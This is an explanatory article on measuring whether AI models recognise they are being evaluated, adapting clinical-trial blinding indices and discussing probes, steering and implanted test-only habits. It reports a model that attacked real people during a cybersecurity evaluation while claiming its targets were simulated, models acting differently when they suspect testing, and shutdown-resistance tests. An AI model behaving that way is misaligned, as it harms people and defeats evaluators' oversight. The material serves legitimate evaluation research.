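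AISI's late-2026 figure for Claude Mythos 5.2 is 96%, from the research behind *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, describes this as the share of runs in one pre-release test in which the model considered whether it was being evaluated. The model could consider this without concluding that it was. There is also no matching figure for deployment, and if the model raised the question in 96% of real tasks too, it would not be telling tests apart from real use.

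In Anthropic's own measurement of the same model, 43% of transcripts from an automated audit scored 6 or more out of 10. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) explains that an investigator with tools for reading the model's internal state reviews each transcript, and a judge model then scores it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more requires evidence that awareness of a test shaped a substantive choice. A transcript in which the model recognised the test but did not act on it would score at most 5. The comparable figures for three other Claude models were between 32% and 36%.

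| Figure | Model | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | Opus 4.6 | Pairs of conversations in which the model picked out the evaluation when asked |
| 2.3% | Opus 4.6 | Interactions in which the model mentioned evaluation unasked |
| 96% | Mythos 5.2 | Runs of one test in which the model considered whether it was under evaluation |
| 43% | Mythos 5.2 | Audit transcripts in which awareness appeared to shape a choice |

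The 2.3% and 96% figures therefore measure different quantities and don't form a trend, although both concern what models do unprompted. Stated awareness also depends heavily on training and instructions. Li and colleagues cite Anthropic's report that it rose from 20% to 80% over the training of Claude Sonnet 4.5. They also cite work by Apollo Research in which models that don't reason before answering mentioned tests less than 1% of the time, though their behavior didn't obviously suggest they were unaware. Most of the open-weight models in *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* hardly ever mentioned a test, and removing instructions that told models to reflect on their own thinking eliminated stated awareness even in capable models.

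Anthropic accepts that a model's reasoning text does not show all of its evaluation awareness. It says that Claude Mythos 5 has significant rates of evaluation awareness, which is "not always verbalized".

Reasoning can also mislead in the other direction, when a model states a belief that it may not hold. During one of the UK institute's cybersecurity evaluations in July 2026, Mythos 5 tried to attack real people unconnected to the task by tampering with software they might use. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues reran the situation in simulation (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, 2026). The model often reasoned, with invalid justifications, that its targets were part of the simulation. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people.

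When a model behaves badly and its reasoning describes the situation as simulated, it may have convinced itself of this while it was working, or it may have been writing an excuse. Evaluators cannot tell which from its reasoning or its answer. Järviniemi and colleagues advise them to still treat the bad behaviour as important evidence of misalignment.

### Reading activations

A linear probe uses a model's internal activations, so it needs neither an answer nor a written remark from the model. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, the August 2026 study of six open-weight models, compared what probes detected with what the same models wrote. The researchers built each probe from 16 pairs of prompts with the same content but different framing, one telling the model it was talking to a real user and the other telling it that it was talking to an AI evaluator. They recorded the activations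 for each prompt and averaged the differences within pairs to find a direction. A new prompt's score is the position of its activations along that direction.

The probes were tested on real chatbot conversations and questions from MASK, a benchmark of honesty. Their AUROC of more than 0.7 applies to each model's best layer, and other layers did much worse. In the Nemotron model, the probe worked in the earliest layers but fell to about chance in later ones, while in the Olmo models some layers scored below chance. The best layer's score somewhat overstates how well the probes work, because a few of many layers will score well by luck. The conversations and benchmark questions also differed in topic, style and length, so a probe could score well without detecting whether the model believes it is being tested.

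To measure stated awareness, the researchers had each model answer 1,000 MASK questions three times. Another model, GPT-5.4, scored every response from 0 (no sign of awareness) to 3 (adapting strategically to a test). The share of responses scoring above 0 ranged from 0.17% for Nemotron to 6.1% for Olmo3-32B.

The rank correlation between probe scores and stated awareness never exceeded 0.19 in any layer of any model, and in four of the six models the probe's best correlation was lower than that of a random direction. But stated awareness was too rare for a high correlation to be possible. If 6% of responses mention a test, a probe that ranked all of them above the rest would still reach a correlation of only about 0.41. For Nemotron the maximum is about 0.07. Every prompt also came from a benchmark, so the comparison could show only whether the probe separated more obvious tests from less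 obvious ones. The result is good evidence that neither probing nor reading the reasoning can replace the other, but weaker evidence that the two are unrelated.

Steering suggests that the probe's direction and stated awareness are connected. In the four steered models, pushing activations towards the evaluation end of that direction raised the average score for stated awareness by between 0.2 and 1.5 points. The effect was irregular in Qwen3-32B, which sometimes returned nothing under strong steering. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* reports a case that fits latent awareness better, in a model trained to behave differently in tests. Steering the model along a direction for recognising the situation made it behave more as it did in tests, without a matching increase in how much it mentioned tests.

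Outside evaluators can rarely use these methods on leading commercial models, because developers don't normally give them access to the activations. Developers can use them, but they still have to decide which layer and direction to trust.

### Implanting a habit that gives the belief away

Behaviour can also reveal a belief if nothing else is likely to have caused it, but ordinary behaviour usually has other plausible causes. A model may refuse a request because it suspects a test or because the request is harmful. Similarly, a patient may buy a remedy because they suspect they are taking a placebo or because they slept badly.

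Hua, Qin and colleagues got around this in *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models to Act Like They Are Deployed* (2025) by giving a model a harmless habit that it would show only in tests. They further trained a 49-billion-parameter Nemotron model on invented documents in which evaluators like Python code with type hints (optional labels for the kind of data a piece of code handles) and ordinary users prefer simpler code without them. If the model then adds type hints more often than usual, it probably believes it is being tested, whether or not it mentions a test.

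A follow-up experiment used the simplest version of this model to find out how much awareness goes unstated. The researchers gave it programming problems and told it outright in the prompt whether it was in evaluation or deployment. The original model had used type hints about 12% of the time in both settings. When the trained model could reason first, it used them about 70% of the time in evaluations and 12% in deployment, and it mentioned the evaluation in essentially all of the extra cases. When told to answer immediately, it almost never mentioned evaluation, yet it still used type hints in about 25% of evaluation runs and 11% of deployment runs. The remaining 14-point gap is a sign of latent awareness.

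These rates give a minimum for the share of runs in which the model acted on the belief that it was in a test. Suppose it always used type hints when it held that belief and otherwise used them at the normal rate of 12%. A rate of 70% would then mean it held the belief in about 66% of runs, because 0.66 + 0.34 × 12% comes to 70%. The true share was higher if the model sometimes held the belief without using type hints, which is likely because the prompts had told it where it was. For the runs without reasoning, the same calculation gives about 16%.

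The researchers also regenerated each response that mentioned the evaluation until the mention disappeared or they had made 20 attempts. About half of the replacement responses still contained type hints, far more than the normal rate. Throwing out the runs in which a model mentions a test therefore doesn't leave only runs in which it is unaware.

So far this is a small experiment with one main model, one habit and very blunt prompts. Other prompt wordings produced much less of the habit, and more elaborately trained versions of the model showed it less reliably. The method also changes the model under study. A developer could implant the habit in a copy instead, but the added training might make the copy more likely than the original to recognise a test or to mention it.

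## Blinding indices and how to compute them for a model

Trialists use three blinding indices: the James index (1996), the Bang index (2004), and a third that Petroff, Bacak and colleagues proposed in *A simple blinding index for randomized controlled trials* (2024) because they thought the first two could mislead. An evaluator can compute all three for a model by treating evaluation and deployment as the two trial arms. The results often conflict, mostly because the indices differ in how they count "don't know" answers and how they score a model that tends to make the same guess in both settings.

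### The three formulas

In the insomnia trial, 60 participants in the drug arm guessed drug, 20 guessed placebo and 20 said they didn't know. In the placebo arm, 30 guessed drug, 45 guessed placebo and 25 said they didn't know.

The Bang index has a separate value for each arm:

Bang = (right guesses − wrong guesses) / everyone in the arm

For the drug arm this is (60 − 20)/100 = 0.40, and for the placebo arm (45 − 30)/100 = 0.15. Adding the two gives 0.55 for the whole trial.

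The simple index leaves out the don't-knows and compares how often each arm guessed "drug":

Simple = share of guessers in the drug arm who said "drug" − share of guessers in the placebo arm who said "drug"

In this example, the simple index is 60/80 − 30/75 = 0.35. The statin trial's gaps of 28 and 13 percentage points, given earlier, are simple indices of 0.28 and 0.13.

The James index is more complicated. Muñoz Laguna and colleagues give it as

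James = [1 + D + (1 − D) × (O − E)/E] / 2

where D is the share of all participants who answered "don't know". O is a weighted share of the guesses, in which a right guess counts 0 and a wrong guess counts 0.5, and E is the value O would have if guesses were unrelated to treatment. The 0.5 appears in both O and E, so it cancels, and the formula reduces to

James = D + (1 − D) × R/2

where R is the number of wrong guesses divided by the number expected by chance. In the insomnia trial, 45 of 200 people didn't know, so D is 0.225. There were 50 wrong guesses. By chance there would have been (65 × 80 + 90 × 75)/155 = 77, because 65 people guessed placebo, 90 guessed drug, and the arms had 80 and 75 guessers. R is therefore 0.65, and the James index is 0.225 + 0.775 × 0.65/2 = 0.48.

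| Index | Range | Value when both arms answer alike | Usual 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| James | 0 to 1 | 0.5 if everyone guesses, rising to 1 if nobody does | Normal approximation, sometimes with a standard error from leaving out one participant at a time |
| Bang, one arm | −1 to 1 | 0 if guesses split evenly, otherwise positive in one arm and equally negative in the other | Normal approximation |
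| Bang, sum | −2 to 2 | 0 | Normal approximation |
| Simple | −1 to 1 | 0 | Wilson method |

A high James index means good blinding, whereas good blinding puts the Bang sum and the simple index near 0.

The normal-approximation interval is the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. For one arm's Bang index, the standard error is the square root of (c + w − (c − w)²)/n, where c and w are the shares of right and wrong guesses and n is the size of the arm. The drug arm's standard error is 0.08, so its interval runs from 0.24 to 0.56. The Wilson interval instead contains the true proportions for which the observed proportion would be unsurprising, and it still works when everyone gives the same answer.

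### Why the indices disagree

In the Chinese acupuncture trial described earlier, all 42 people in the real arm and 19 of the 21 (90%) in the sham arm guessed "real", which is a same-guess pattern. The Bang index is 1 for the real arm, the highest possible value, and (2 − 19)/21 = −0.81 for the sham arm.

The guesses differed little between the arms, although the first figure alone suggests complete unblinding. Only two people guessed "sham", and both had received it. The simple index is 42/42 − 19/21 = 0.10, and the Bang sum is 0.19. The 95% interval for the simple index runs from −0.01 to 0.29, so the trial doesn't rule out a moderate leak.

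Petroff and colleagues argue that blinding succeeds when both arms hold the same beliefs, whatever those beliefs are. The single-arm Bang index assumes that well-blinded people guess each way equally often, which need not be true. Optimists may expect the real treatment, and so may people who know that two in three participants receive it. Similarly, a model that can't tell tests from real conversations may answer "real" in both if it assumes that most conversations are real.

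The James index for the acupuncture trial is 0.44, just below the usual cutoff of 0.5 for adequate blinding. Muñoz Laguna and colleagues attribute this partly to the questionnaire, which had no "don't know" option.

Such conflicts affect published conclusions. *Transcutaneous spinal cord stimulation combined with robotic-assisted body weight-supported treadmill training*, a 2025 trial with 27 participants, reported successful blinding by the James index but inadequate blinding of the stimulation group by the Bang index. Among those who guessed, 12 of 13 in the stimulation group and 9 of 10 in the sham group thought they had received real stimulation. The simple index for these guesses is 0.02.

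The four invented tables below, which Petroff and colleagues used, make the differences clearer. Each has 100 people per arm. The second-to-last column shows the simple index with the don't-knows left out, and the last column shows it with them divided equally between the two guesses, as Petroff and colleagues recommend.

| What participants do | James | Bang, each arm | Simple, don't-knows left out | Simple, don't-knows divided |
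|---|---|---|---|---|
| All guess, half of them right | 0.50 | 0 and 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Half guess right, half don't know | 0.50 | 0.50 and 0.50 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 15% guess right, 85% don't know | 0.85 | 0.15 and 0.15 | 1 | 0.15 |
| All guess wrong | 1 | −1 and −1 | −1 | −1 |

The James index is the same for random guessing as for a trial in which half the participants knew their treatment. It also gives a perfect score when everyone is wrong. Arandjelović (2012), in *A New Framework for Interpreting the Outcomes*, points out that consistently wrong guesses are a sign of unblinding. For example, if a drug made people feel worse, they might notice the effect and wrongly conclude that they were on the placebo.

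### A worked example with 400 runs

As of December 2026, no published study appears to have applied the James, Bang or simple index to evaluation awareness. *Do LLMs Know They Are Being Tested?* (2025) defines an "Evaluation Awareness Index", but calculates it from changes in a model's reasoning, hedging and answers between conditions rather than from guesses. Each change is standardised against the others in the study, so a score of 0 means that the model's behaviour shifted by an average amount, not that it had no awareness.

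The following numbers are therefore invented. An evaluator asks a model about 200 evaluation runs and 200 deployment runs.

| Setting | "Test" | "Real" | Don't know | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluation | 160 | 20 | 20 | 200 |
| Deployment | 60 | 110 | 30 | 200 |

The Bang index is (160 − 20)/200 = 0.70 for evaluation and (110 − 60)/200 = 0.25 for deployment, with 95% intervals of 0.61 to 0.79 and 0.13 to 0.37. The model is usually right in evaluation and is right somewhat more often than wrong in deployment. The two indices sum to 0.95 out of a possible 2, so the model's answers differ considerably between the settings.

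The simple index is 160/180 − 60/170 = 0.89 − 0.35 = 0.54, with an interval of 0.44 to 0.61. Among the model's definite answers, "test" is 54 percentage points more common in evaluation than in deployment.

For the James index, D is 50/400 = 0.125. The model made 80 wrong guesses, and chance would have produced (130 × 180 + 220 × 170)/350 = 173.7, so R is 80/173.7 = 0.46. The index is 0.125 + 0.875 × 0.46/2 = 0.33, with an interval of about 0.28 to 0.37. *How effective is your blinding?* (Gore and Paranjpe, 2015) describes the usual reading, that an interval entirely below 0.5 is evidence of poor blinding. All three indices indicate that the model can tell the settings apart.

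The simple index is the most useful of the three to an evaluator because it is the factor t − d in the bias formula given earlier. The evaluator needs a different experiment to measure the other factor, how much the belief changes behaviour.

The Bang values also measure the model's overall lean toward guessing "test" or "real". With equal numbers of runs in each setting, half their sum measures separation and half their difference measures lean. Here half the difference is (0.70 − 0.25)/2 = 0.225, which equals the excess of "test" over "real" guesses as a fraction of all runs, (220 − 130)/400.

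### From blinding indices to classifier scores

AI researchers usually score how well a model recognizes evaluations with classifier metrics. When the model has to choose between "test" and "real", these metrics contain the same information as the blinding indices.

Sensitivity, s, is the share of evaluation runs that the model calls tests. Specificity, c, is the share of deployment runs that it calls real, so it calls the remaining 1 − c tests. The simple index is then

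s − (1 − c) = s + c − 1

Statisticians call this quantity Youden's J. *Balanced Accuracy* (2025) recommends it for choosing the cutoff of an AI judge, a model that grades other models' output.

With a forced choice, the share of right guesses minus the share of wrong ones is s − (1 − s) = 2s − 1 in evaluation and 2c − 1 in deployment. These are the two Bang values, and they sum to 2(s + c − 1), twice the simple index. The same relation holds when the model can answer "don't know", if the evaluator divides those answers equally between the two guesses. In the 400-run example, this gives a simple index of 0.475, half the Bang values' sum of 0.95.

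To get the AUROC of a single yes-or-no guess, take one evaluation run and one deployment run at random. The evaluation run ranks higher if the model labels both correctly, which has probability sc. The runs tie if the model gives both the same label, which has probability s(1 − c) + (1 − s)c, and a tie counts as half a success. Therefore

AUROC = sc + [s(1 − c) + (1 − s)c]/2 = (s + c)/2 = (1 + simple index)/2

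Without the don't-knows, the example has a sensitivity of 0.89, a specificity of 0.65 and an AUROC of 0.77.

The last formula doesn't apply to graded scores such as P(eval). A graded score has a different simple index at every cutoff, and AUROC combines the performance at all of them. For example, *ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) inserts shutdown requests into recorded sessions to see whether AI agents will stop. To find out how test-like the edited sessions look, it has two other models rate transcripts from 0 (real) to 1 (evaluation).

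On transcripts of known source, the two judges gave evaluation transcripts an average score of 0.966 and deployment transcripts 0.807. The AUROC was 0.942, and at a cutoff of 0.95 sensitivity was 90.0% and specificity 91.8%, which gives a simple index of 0.82. With the more obvious cutoff of 0.5, the index could not have exceeded 0.39, because at least 61% of the deployment transcripts must have scored 0.5 or more for their average to be 0.807. The judges separated the two kinds very well, but they also rated most real conversations as looking like tests. Biyani and colleagues chose the 0.95 cutoff using the same transcripts, so it would probably do slightly worse on new ones.

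*LLMs as Signal Detectors* (2026) uses the criterion to measure how readily a detector reports a signal, which AUROC does not capture. The criterion comes from signal detection theory, a framework from the study of perception.

### What a recognition rate from tests leaves open

If a model labels 80% of evaluation runs as tests, its simple index is 0.8 minus the share of deployment runs it labels as tests. The index is 0.8 if it labels no deployment runs as tests, 0 if it labels 80% of them as tests, and −0.2 if it labels all of them as tests. The recognition rate on evaluation runs alone therefore can't show whether the model distinguishes evaluation from deployment.

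Li and colleagues report that three frontier models gave a group of benchmarks an average P(eval) above 0.83. In their separate comparison of real coding sessions, the averages were 0.41 for sessions by Claude Opus, 0.53 for GPT models and 0.60 for Gemini models. The judges and questions differed, so subtracting one figure from the other wouldn't give a proper index. Still, real sessions also drew considerable suspicion of being tests.

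The judges in ShutdownMod rated shutdown tests built from real developers' sessions at 0.79 on average, slightly below the 0.81 they gave real deployment transcripts. Without the deployment figure, 0.79 could be mistaken for strong recognition of the tests. The two sets differ in their tasks and length, so the comparison doesn't prove that the tests would pass as real.

### The weight of "don't know"

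The James index rises as more people answer "don't know", and how many do so depends partly on how the question is worded. Petroff and colleagues report that in a continuing trial comparing a heart procedure with a sham, 29% of patients answered "don't know" at one site and 72% at another. If everyone else were guessing at random, the James index would be 0.64 at the first site and 0.86 at the second, although blinding would be equally good at both.

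A trial of spinal manipulation for back pain shows the effect within one group of patients. In *Successful Blinding or Wishful Thinking?*, Gevers‐Montoro, Muñoz Laguna and colleagues (2026) asked 98 participants whether they had received a real treatment, first as a yes-or-no question and then on a scale of certainty with "uncertain" in the middle. After four weeks, the James index was 0.47 from the first question and 0.62 from the second. The simple index was near 0 for both questions (0.06 and −0.05).

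For a model, a change to the prompt could have the same effect. Suppose a more cautious instruction turned half the guesses in every cell of the 400-run table into "don't know" without changing the model's evaluation awareness. The James index would double from 0.33 to 0.66 and pass the usual cutoff. The Bang values would halve to 0.35 and 0.125. The simple index, calculated without the "don't know" answers, would stay at 0.54.

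Petroff and colleagues would remove the "don't know" option and have people with no idea pick an arm at random. They acknowledge that some may refuse to answer, which leaves gaps in the data. An evaluator can use both approaches by allowing "don't know", then asking for a guess, as the statin trial did, and reporting both tables.

### Arbitrary cutoffs and weights

Trialists commonly treat a James index above 0.5, or a Bang index between −0.2 and 0.2, as adequate blinding. Some use a looser limit of 0.3 for the Bang index. *Between-group differences in resting-state functional connectivity within the brain’s extended triple-network*, an October 2026 trial of chiropractic adjustments, used 0.30 but allowed that values near 1 in one arm and −1 in the other might also mean blinding had succeeded. The simple index has no agreed cutoff. Muñoz Laguna and colleagues call the existing cutoffs ad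 hoc and prefer that trialists report estimates with confidence intervals.

In a 2012 critique, Arandjelović explains that a cutoff is hard to justify because no observable quantity shows what the right threshold would be, and one person's answer can reverse the verdict. If 60 of 100 people guess right and 40 guess wrong, the Bang index is 0.20, which fails the strict limit. If one of the correct guessers had guessed wrong, the index would be 0.18, which passes. When a questionnaire offers degrees of certainty, the weights are equally arbitrary, because somebody has to decide how much more "strongly believe" counts than "somewhat believe". More detailed answers can therefore produce a worse assessment.

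Another part of the critique is weaker. *Assessing Blinding in Clinical Trials*, a conference paper by Arandjelović, simulated a trial in which people in both arms gradually moved from "don't know" to the right answer, and reported that the James and Bang indices disagreed about the direction of the change. With the definitions used here, they agree. Each arm began with 60 don't-knows, 30 right guesses and 10 wrong ones, which gives a James index of 0.70 and a Bang index of 0.20. After ten people in each arm switch, the indices are 0.60 and 0.30, and both show worse blinding. The paper also gives the Bang index a range of −0.5 to 0.5 instead of −1 to 1, so the reported conflict probably comes from its formulas. The indices do diverge when people who don't know start guessing at random, which lowers the James index but leaves the Bang index about the same.

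Participants can also have some information about their assignment when the result is within the cutoff. Muñoz Laguna and colleagues include a trial in which cardiologists guessed whether AI or a human sonographer had first interpreted a heart scan. The Bang values were only 0.07 and 0.09, and the James index was 0.68. But with 3,495 answers, the simple index was 0.14 with an interval of 0.10 to 0.19, so the cardiologists almost certainly had some clue.

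An evaluator can derive a less arbitrary limit from the bias formula. If a model's belief that it is being tested could change its rate of deception by up to 10 percentage points, and the evaluator can accept an error of 1 point, the simple index must be no more than 0.1. The limit would be much higher for a behaviour that hardly depends on this belief.

### Intervals with no width

The normal approximation fails when everyone in an arm gives the same answer. For the real arm of the acupuncture trial, it gives the Bang index a 95% interval of 1 to 1, which implies no uncertainty despite a sample of only 42 people. The sham arm's interval runs from −1.06 to −0.56, although the index cannot go below −1.

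This problem can easily arise in small AI evaluations. If a model labels all 20 of its evaluation runs as tests, the usual formula again gives an interval of 1 to 1. The Wilson method gives an interval of 84% to 100% for the recognition rate, which corresponds to a Bang index of 0.68 to 1.

The James index has a similar problem near its maximum. Gore and Paranjpe simulated 500 trials of 100 people from each of several tables. The normal approximation was adequate when the index averaged 0.85, but when it averaged 0.95, the simulated values failed every test of normality.

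### Averages that hide opposite patterns

An index near 0 for a whole evaluation can conceal strong recognition in its parts. For example, a model might label 80% of coding tests and 20% of real coding sessions as tests, but 20% of chat tests and 80% of real chats. The simple index is then 0.6 for coding and −0.6 for chat. If there are equal numbers of coding and chat runs, the model labels half of the tests and half of the real sessions as tests, so the pooled index is 0. But the model still responds to the difference between evaluation and deployment, and its behaviour could differ between them.

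Gevers‐Montoro and colleagues found a Bang sum of 0.13 across their whole trial, with 0.38 among people with a university degree (interval −0.06 to 0.82) and −0.15 among those with a high school education (−0.66 to 0.36). The two intervals are wide and overlap, so the difference may be due to chance. It is still a reason to publish the counts for each group, or for each type of task, along with the total.

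### Repeated runs of one scenario

The intervals in the 400-run example assume that every run is independent. But an evaluator may have written ten test scenarios and run each one 20 times. If one scenario contains a fake-looking web address, the model may notice it in all 20 runs, and those runs provide little more information than one would.

The problem is larger when runs of the same scenario are more similar. With a correlation of 0.5 between them, the variance is 1 + 19 × 0.5 = 10.5 times as large as for independent runs, so the 200 evaluation runs carry about as much information as 19 independent ones. If the deployment runs were grouped the same way, the interval for the simple index would be about three times as wide, roughly 0.25 to 0.8 instead of 0.44 to 0.61.

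A common remedy is to resample whole scenarios. The evaluator draws ten scenarios at random, allowing repeats, keeps all the runs of each, and recalculates the index. After several thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the results form the interval. Biyani and colleagues resampled tasks this way for rates of resistance to shutdown, because their 63,000 test results came from only 50 tasks or sessions in each of three collections. The method is unreliable with very few scenarios, and it can't show how a model would respond to kinds of scenario that nobody wrote.

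### When tests are rare

None of the indices shows how likely a particular "test" guess is to be right, because that also depends on how common tests are. Take a model with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.8, and suppose that one conversation in 1,000 is a test. A million conversations would contain:

- 1,000 tests, of which the model calls 900 tests
- 999,000 real conversations, of which it calls 199,800 tests

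Only 900 of the 200,700 "test" guesses are right, or 0.45%. Raising specificity to 0.99 would increase this to only 8%. In EvalDetectBench, where 413 of the 746 transcripts come from evaluations, the original model's "test" guesses would be right 85% of the time, although its simple index is 0.7 in both cases.

Base rates also affect how evaluators should interpret suspicion in a mixed stream of conversations. *Balanced Accuracy* shows that a classifier flags an overall share of (1 − c) + J × p, where 1 − c is the false-alarm rate, J is Youden's J and p is the true share of positives, which here are tests. In this example, the model would flag 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.001 = 20.07% of conversations. If tests became ten times as common, the figure would rise only to 20.7%, because nearly all the flags would still be false alarms.

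### When there are more than two possible answers

The Bang and simple indices are designed for two arms. The James index can handle more than two, but a model guessing what a test measures may have dozens of possible answers. A November 2026 audit of trial simulators shows another way to set the chance level.

These simulators predict a trial's result from its description. *Does Your Trial Simulator Know What the Drug Does?* (Koyun, 2026) compared predictions made with and without the details of the treatment, to measure how much those details improved the predictions. The comparison is valid only if the remaining text doesn't reveal the treatment. Koyun checked this by asking Claude Haiku 4.5 to guess the missing details from the redacted descriptions.

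The model named the right class of drug 45% of the time and the exact drug 21% of the time. To find the chance level, Koyun shuffled the treatments at random between the trials and scored the same guesses again, which gave 2% for the class and 1% for the exact drug. Always guessing the most common class would score the same on the real and the shuffled answers, so a preference for common guesses can't explain the gap of 43 percentage points. An evaluator could use the same method by asking a model what each test measures, then scoring its guesses against both the correct answers and shuffled ones.

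Koyun concluded that the measured gain from knowing the treatment was a lower bound, because the supposedly blind predictions already drew on some knowledge of it. The redaction removed the drug's name, but the disease, eligibility rules and outcome measure often suggested what kind of drug it was.

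## Why a correct guess need not mean that blinding failed

Blinding indices measure how closely guesses match treatments, whatever the reason for the match. Participants may recognise a drug because it caused a side effect or because it made them better. David Sackett, a pioneer of evidence-based medicine, thought this ambiguity was reason enough not to test blinding. A model's correct guesses are just as ambiguous, because it can identify a test from its layout, from memory or from its own actions during the run.

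### Sackett's objection

The argument against asking for guesses at the end of a trial has four steps.

1. If a treatment works, more people improve in the active arm than in the placebo arm.
2. People who improve tend to guess that they had the active treatment, and people who don't improve tend to guess placebo.
3. Guesses at the end will therefore be right more often than chance, even if nobody had a clue at the start.
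4. So correct guesses at the end don't show that people knew their treatment in time for the knowledge to affect the outcome.

Suppose the sleeping pill in the insomnia trial has no side effects, and after the first dose everyone guesses at random. Over the next month, 70 of the 100 people in the drug arm and 30 of the 100 in the placebo arm start sleeping better. Everyone who sleeps better guesses that they got the drug, and everyone else guesses placebo.

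| Arm | Slept better, guessed drug | Slept no better, guessed placebo |
|---|---|---|
| Drug | 70 | 30 |
| Placebo | 30 | 70 |

Of the 200 guesses, 140 (70%) are right. The simple index is 0.40, the Bang index is 0.40 in each arm and the James index is 0.30, so blinding appears to have failed by all three measures. But the beliefs came after the better sleep and did not contribute to it.

Now suppose that the pill does nothing for sleep but dries the mouth within an hour. That evening 70 people in the drug arm have a dry mouth, and so do 30 in the placebo arm, for other reasons. All 100 conclude that they took the drug, expect to sleep well and later report that they did. The whole apparent benefit now comes from belief, but the final table is the same as before, so any index calculated from it is the same for both trials.

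Step 2 has some direct support from trials of endometrial scratching, in which a clinician takes a small sample of the womb's lining in the hope of making pregnancy more likely. Two trials compared it with a sham procedure and found no evidence of an effect. Lensen, Afroz and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating blinding in trials of endometrial scratching*, asked some of the women to guess their arm at the end, when they knew whether they had conceived. In the scratching arm, all nine who had conceived guessed scratching, compared with 29 of the 57 who had not. In the sham arm, the figures were five of eight and 15 of 62. The numbers are small, but knowing they had conceived made women in both arms more likely to think they had received the real procedure. If scratching had worked, this tendency would have made their guesses more accurate.

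Prior expectations can also make the guesses systematically wrong. Webster, Bishop and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring the success of blinding in placebo-controlled trials*, trace the objection to a stroke-prevention trial that Sackett cited, which tested aspirin and sulfinpyrazone. The clinicians suspected that sulfinpyrazone was better, so they assumed that patients who did well were taking it. Aspirin turned out to be more effective.

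Sackett (2007) noted in *Measuring the success of blinding in RCTs*, a commentary on three reviews of blinded trials, that the tests of blinding covered by the reviews found blinding successful half the time or less. If the objection is right, some of the apparent failures may have occurred because the treatment worked.

### Asking earlier

Webster and colleagues accept that a blinding test can mislead but think trialists should still report the results when they have them. They argue that the test would show whether the clinicians' hunches in the stroke trial differed between the arms, and so could have biased the result, or were balanced, and so could not have.

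This reply doesn't fully answer Sackett. Beliefs can differ between the arms at the end of a trial because the outcomes already differ, and a belief that forms after a stroke can't have caused the stroke. The test can detect the imbalance but can't show when it arose.

The statistician Stephen Senn, whom Webster and colleagues quote, held that a successful double-blind trial ought to produce "unblinding through efficacy". Unblinding that begins with a real benefit can still bias the results, however. Someone who sleeps slightly better in the first week and concludes that they have the real pill may rate the next three weeks too generously, which would exaggerate the pill's effect.

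Asking participants to guess their treatment before any benefit can appear would distinguish the two versions of the insomnia trial. An hour after the first pill, guesses are random if the pill has no side effects, but the simple index is already 0.40 if the pill causes a dry mouth. *Placebo and Side Effects Confound Clinical Trials on New Antitussives*, an article on cough medicines, suggests using timing this way in trials that last for weeks, provided that side effects and benefits appear at different times.

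Early questions have drawbacks too. Wilsey, Deutsch and Marcotte (2016), in *Maintenance of Blinding in Clinical Trials and the Implications for Studying Analgesia*, note that early answers may reflect which treatment people hope they got. According to *Sham controls in device trials for chronic pain*, a question straight after a procedure tests whether the sham was credible, but not whether blinding lasted. Webster and colleagues add that a badly timed question may make participants suspicious. Wilsey and colleagues describe one compromise, which is to ask twice, shortly after randomisation and again at the end.

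Lensen and colleagues randomly assigned women to guess their treatment either in the first two weeks or after three months. The simple index, calculated from the study's counts, was 0.50 for early guesses and 0.44 for late ones, so the women had most of the information behind their guesses before they could know whether they were pregnant. That information probably came from the procedure, since scratching was more painful than the sham (an average of 4.5 out of 10, compared with 1.4) and more often followed by bleeding the next day (67% of women, compared with 16%). Of the 113 women who guessed at both times, 85 gave the same answer.

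### Asking for reasons

Webster and colleagues also want trialists to ask participants why they believe they received a particular treatment. In their example, one participant identifies an antidepressant by a dry mouth and then feels better. Another feels better first and identifies the drug from that. Only the dry mouth gives a participant reason to expect improvement before it happens.

The reasons people give for their guesses are useful but not fully reliable, because people may not know what persuaded them. In the ongoing heart-procedure trial described earlier, staff ask patients whether their guess is based on definite information or is just an assumption. Petroff and colleagues found that patients may count guesses or improbable interpretations as definite information. A question about certainty, like the one in the statin trial, doesn't show what a firm belief is based on either.

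A trial of vitamin C for colds shows why the reason for a correct guess matters. Webster and colleagues report that the vitamin pills tasted sour and the placebo sweet. Vitamin C seemed to work overall, but participants who remained blinded showed no benefit. They take this as evidence that a blinding check prevented a mistaken conclusion. The taste was noticeable from the first pill, before vitamin C could have affected anyone's cold, which supports their reading. But if some people had guessed vitamin C because their colds cleared up quickly, excluding them would also have removed some of any real benefit from the result.

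The invented insomnia table shows how badly this can distort a result. In it, the pill raises the share of people who sleep better by 40 percentage points. Among participants who guess correctly, everyone in the drug arm sleeps better and nobody in the placebo arm does, an apparent effect of 100 points. Among those who guess wrongly, nobody in the drug arm sleeps better and everybody in the placebo arm does, so the pill seems to do great harm.

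### Wishful thinking

In some trials, participants in both arms tend to believe they received the real treatment. Bang (2016), in *Random guess and wishful thinking are the best blinding scenarios*, calls this pattern "wishful thinking". It appeared in the back-pain trial that Gevers‐Montoro and colleagues reanalysed, in which participants had 12 sessions of either real manipulation or a gentler push to the buttocks. The counts below follow from the published Bang values for the yes-or-no question.

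| When asked | Real arm: guessed "real" | Sham arm: guessed "real" |
|---|---|---|
| After the first session | 42 of 49 (86%) | 40 of 49 (82%) |
| After two weeks | 37 of 49 (76%) | 38 of 49 (78%) |
| After four weeks | 38 of 49 (78%) | 35 of 49 (71%) |

Most people in both arms already thought their treatment was real after one session, so weeks of relief can't have created the belief. But improvement may have helped sustain it. After four weeks in the sham arm, about 91% of those whose pain had fallen by at least 25 points out of 100 thought the treatment was real, compared with 54% of the others. In the real arm, the shares were 78% and 82%. The difference may have been small there because the real manipulation made joints crack, which could have convinced people whether or not their pain eased.

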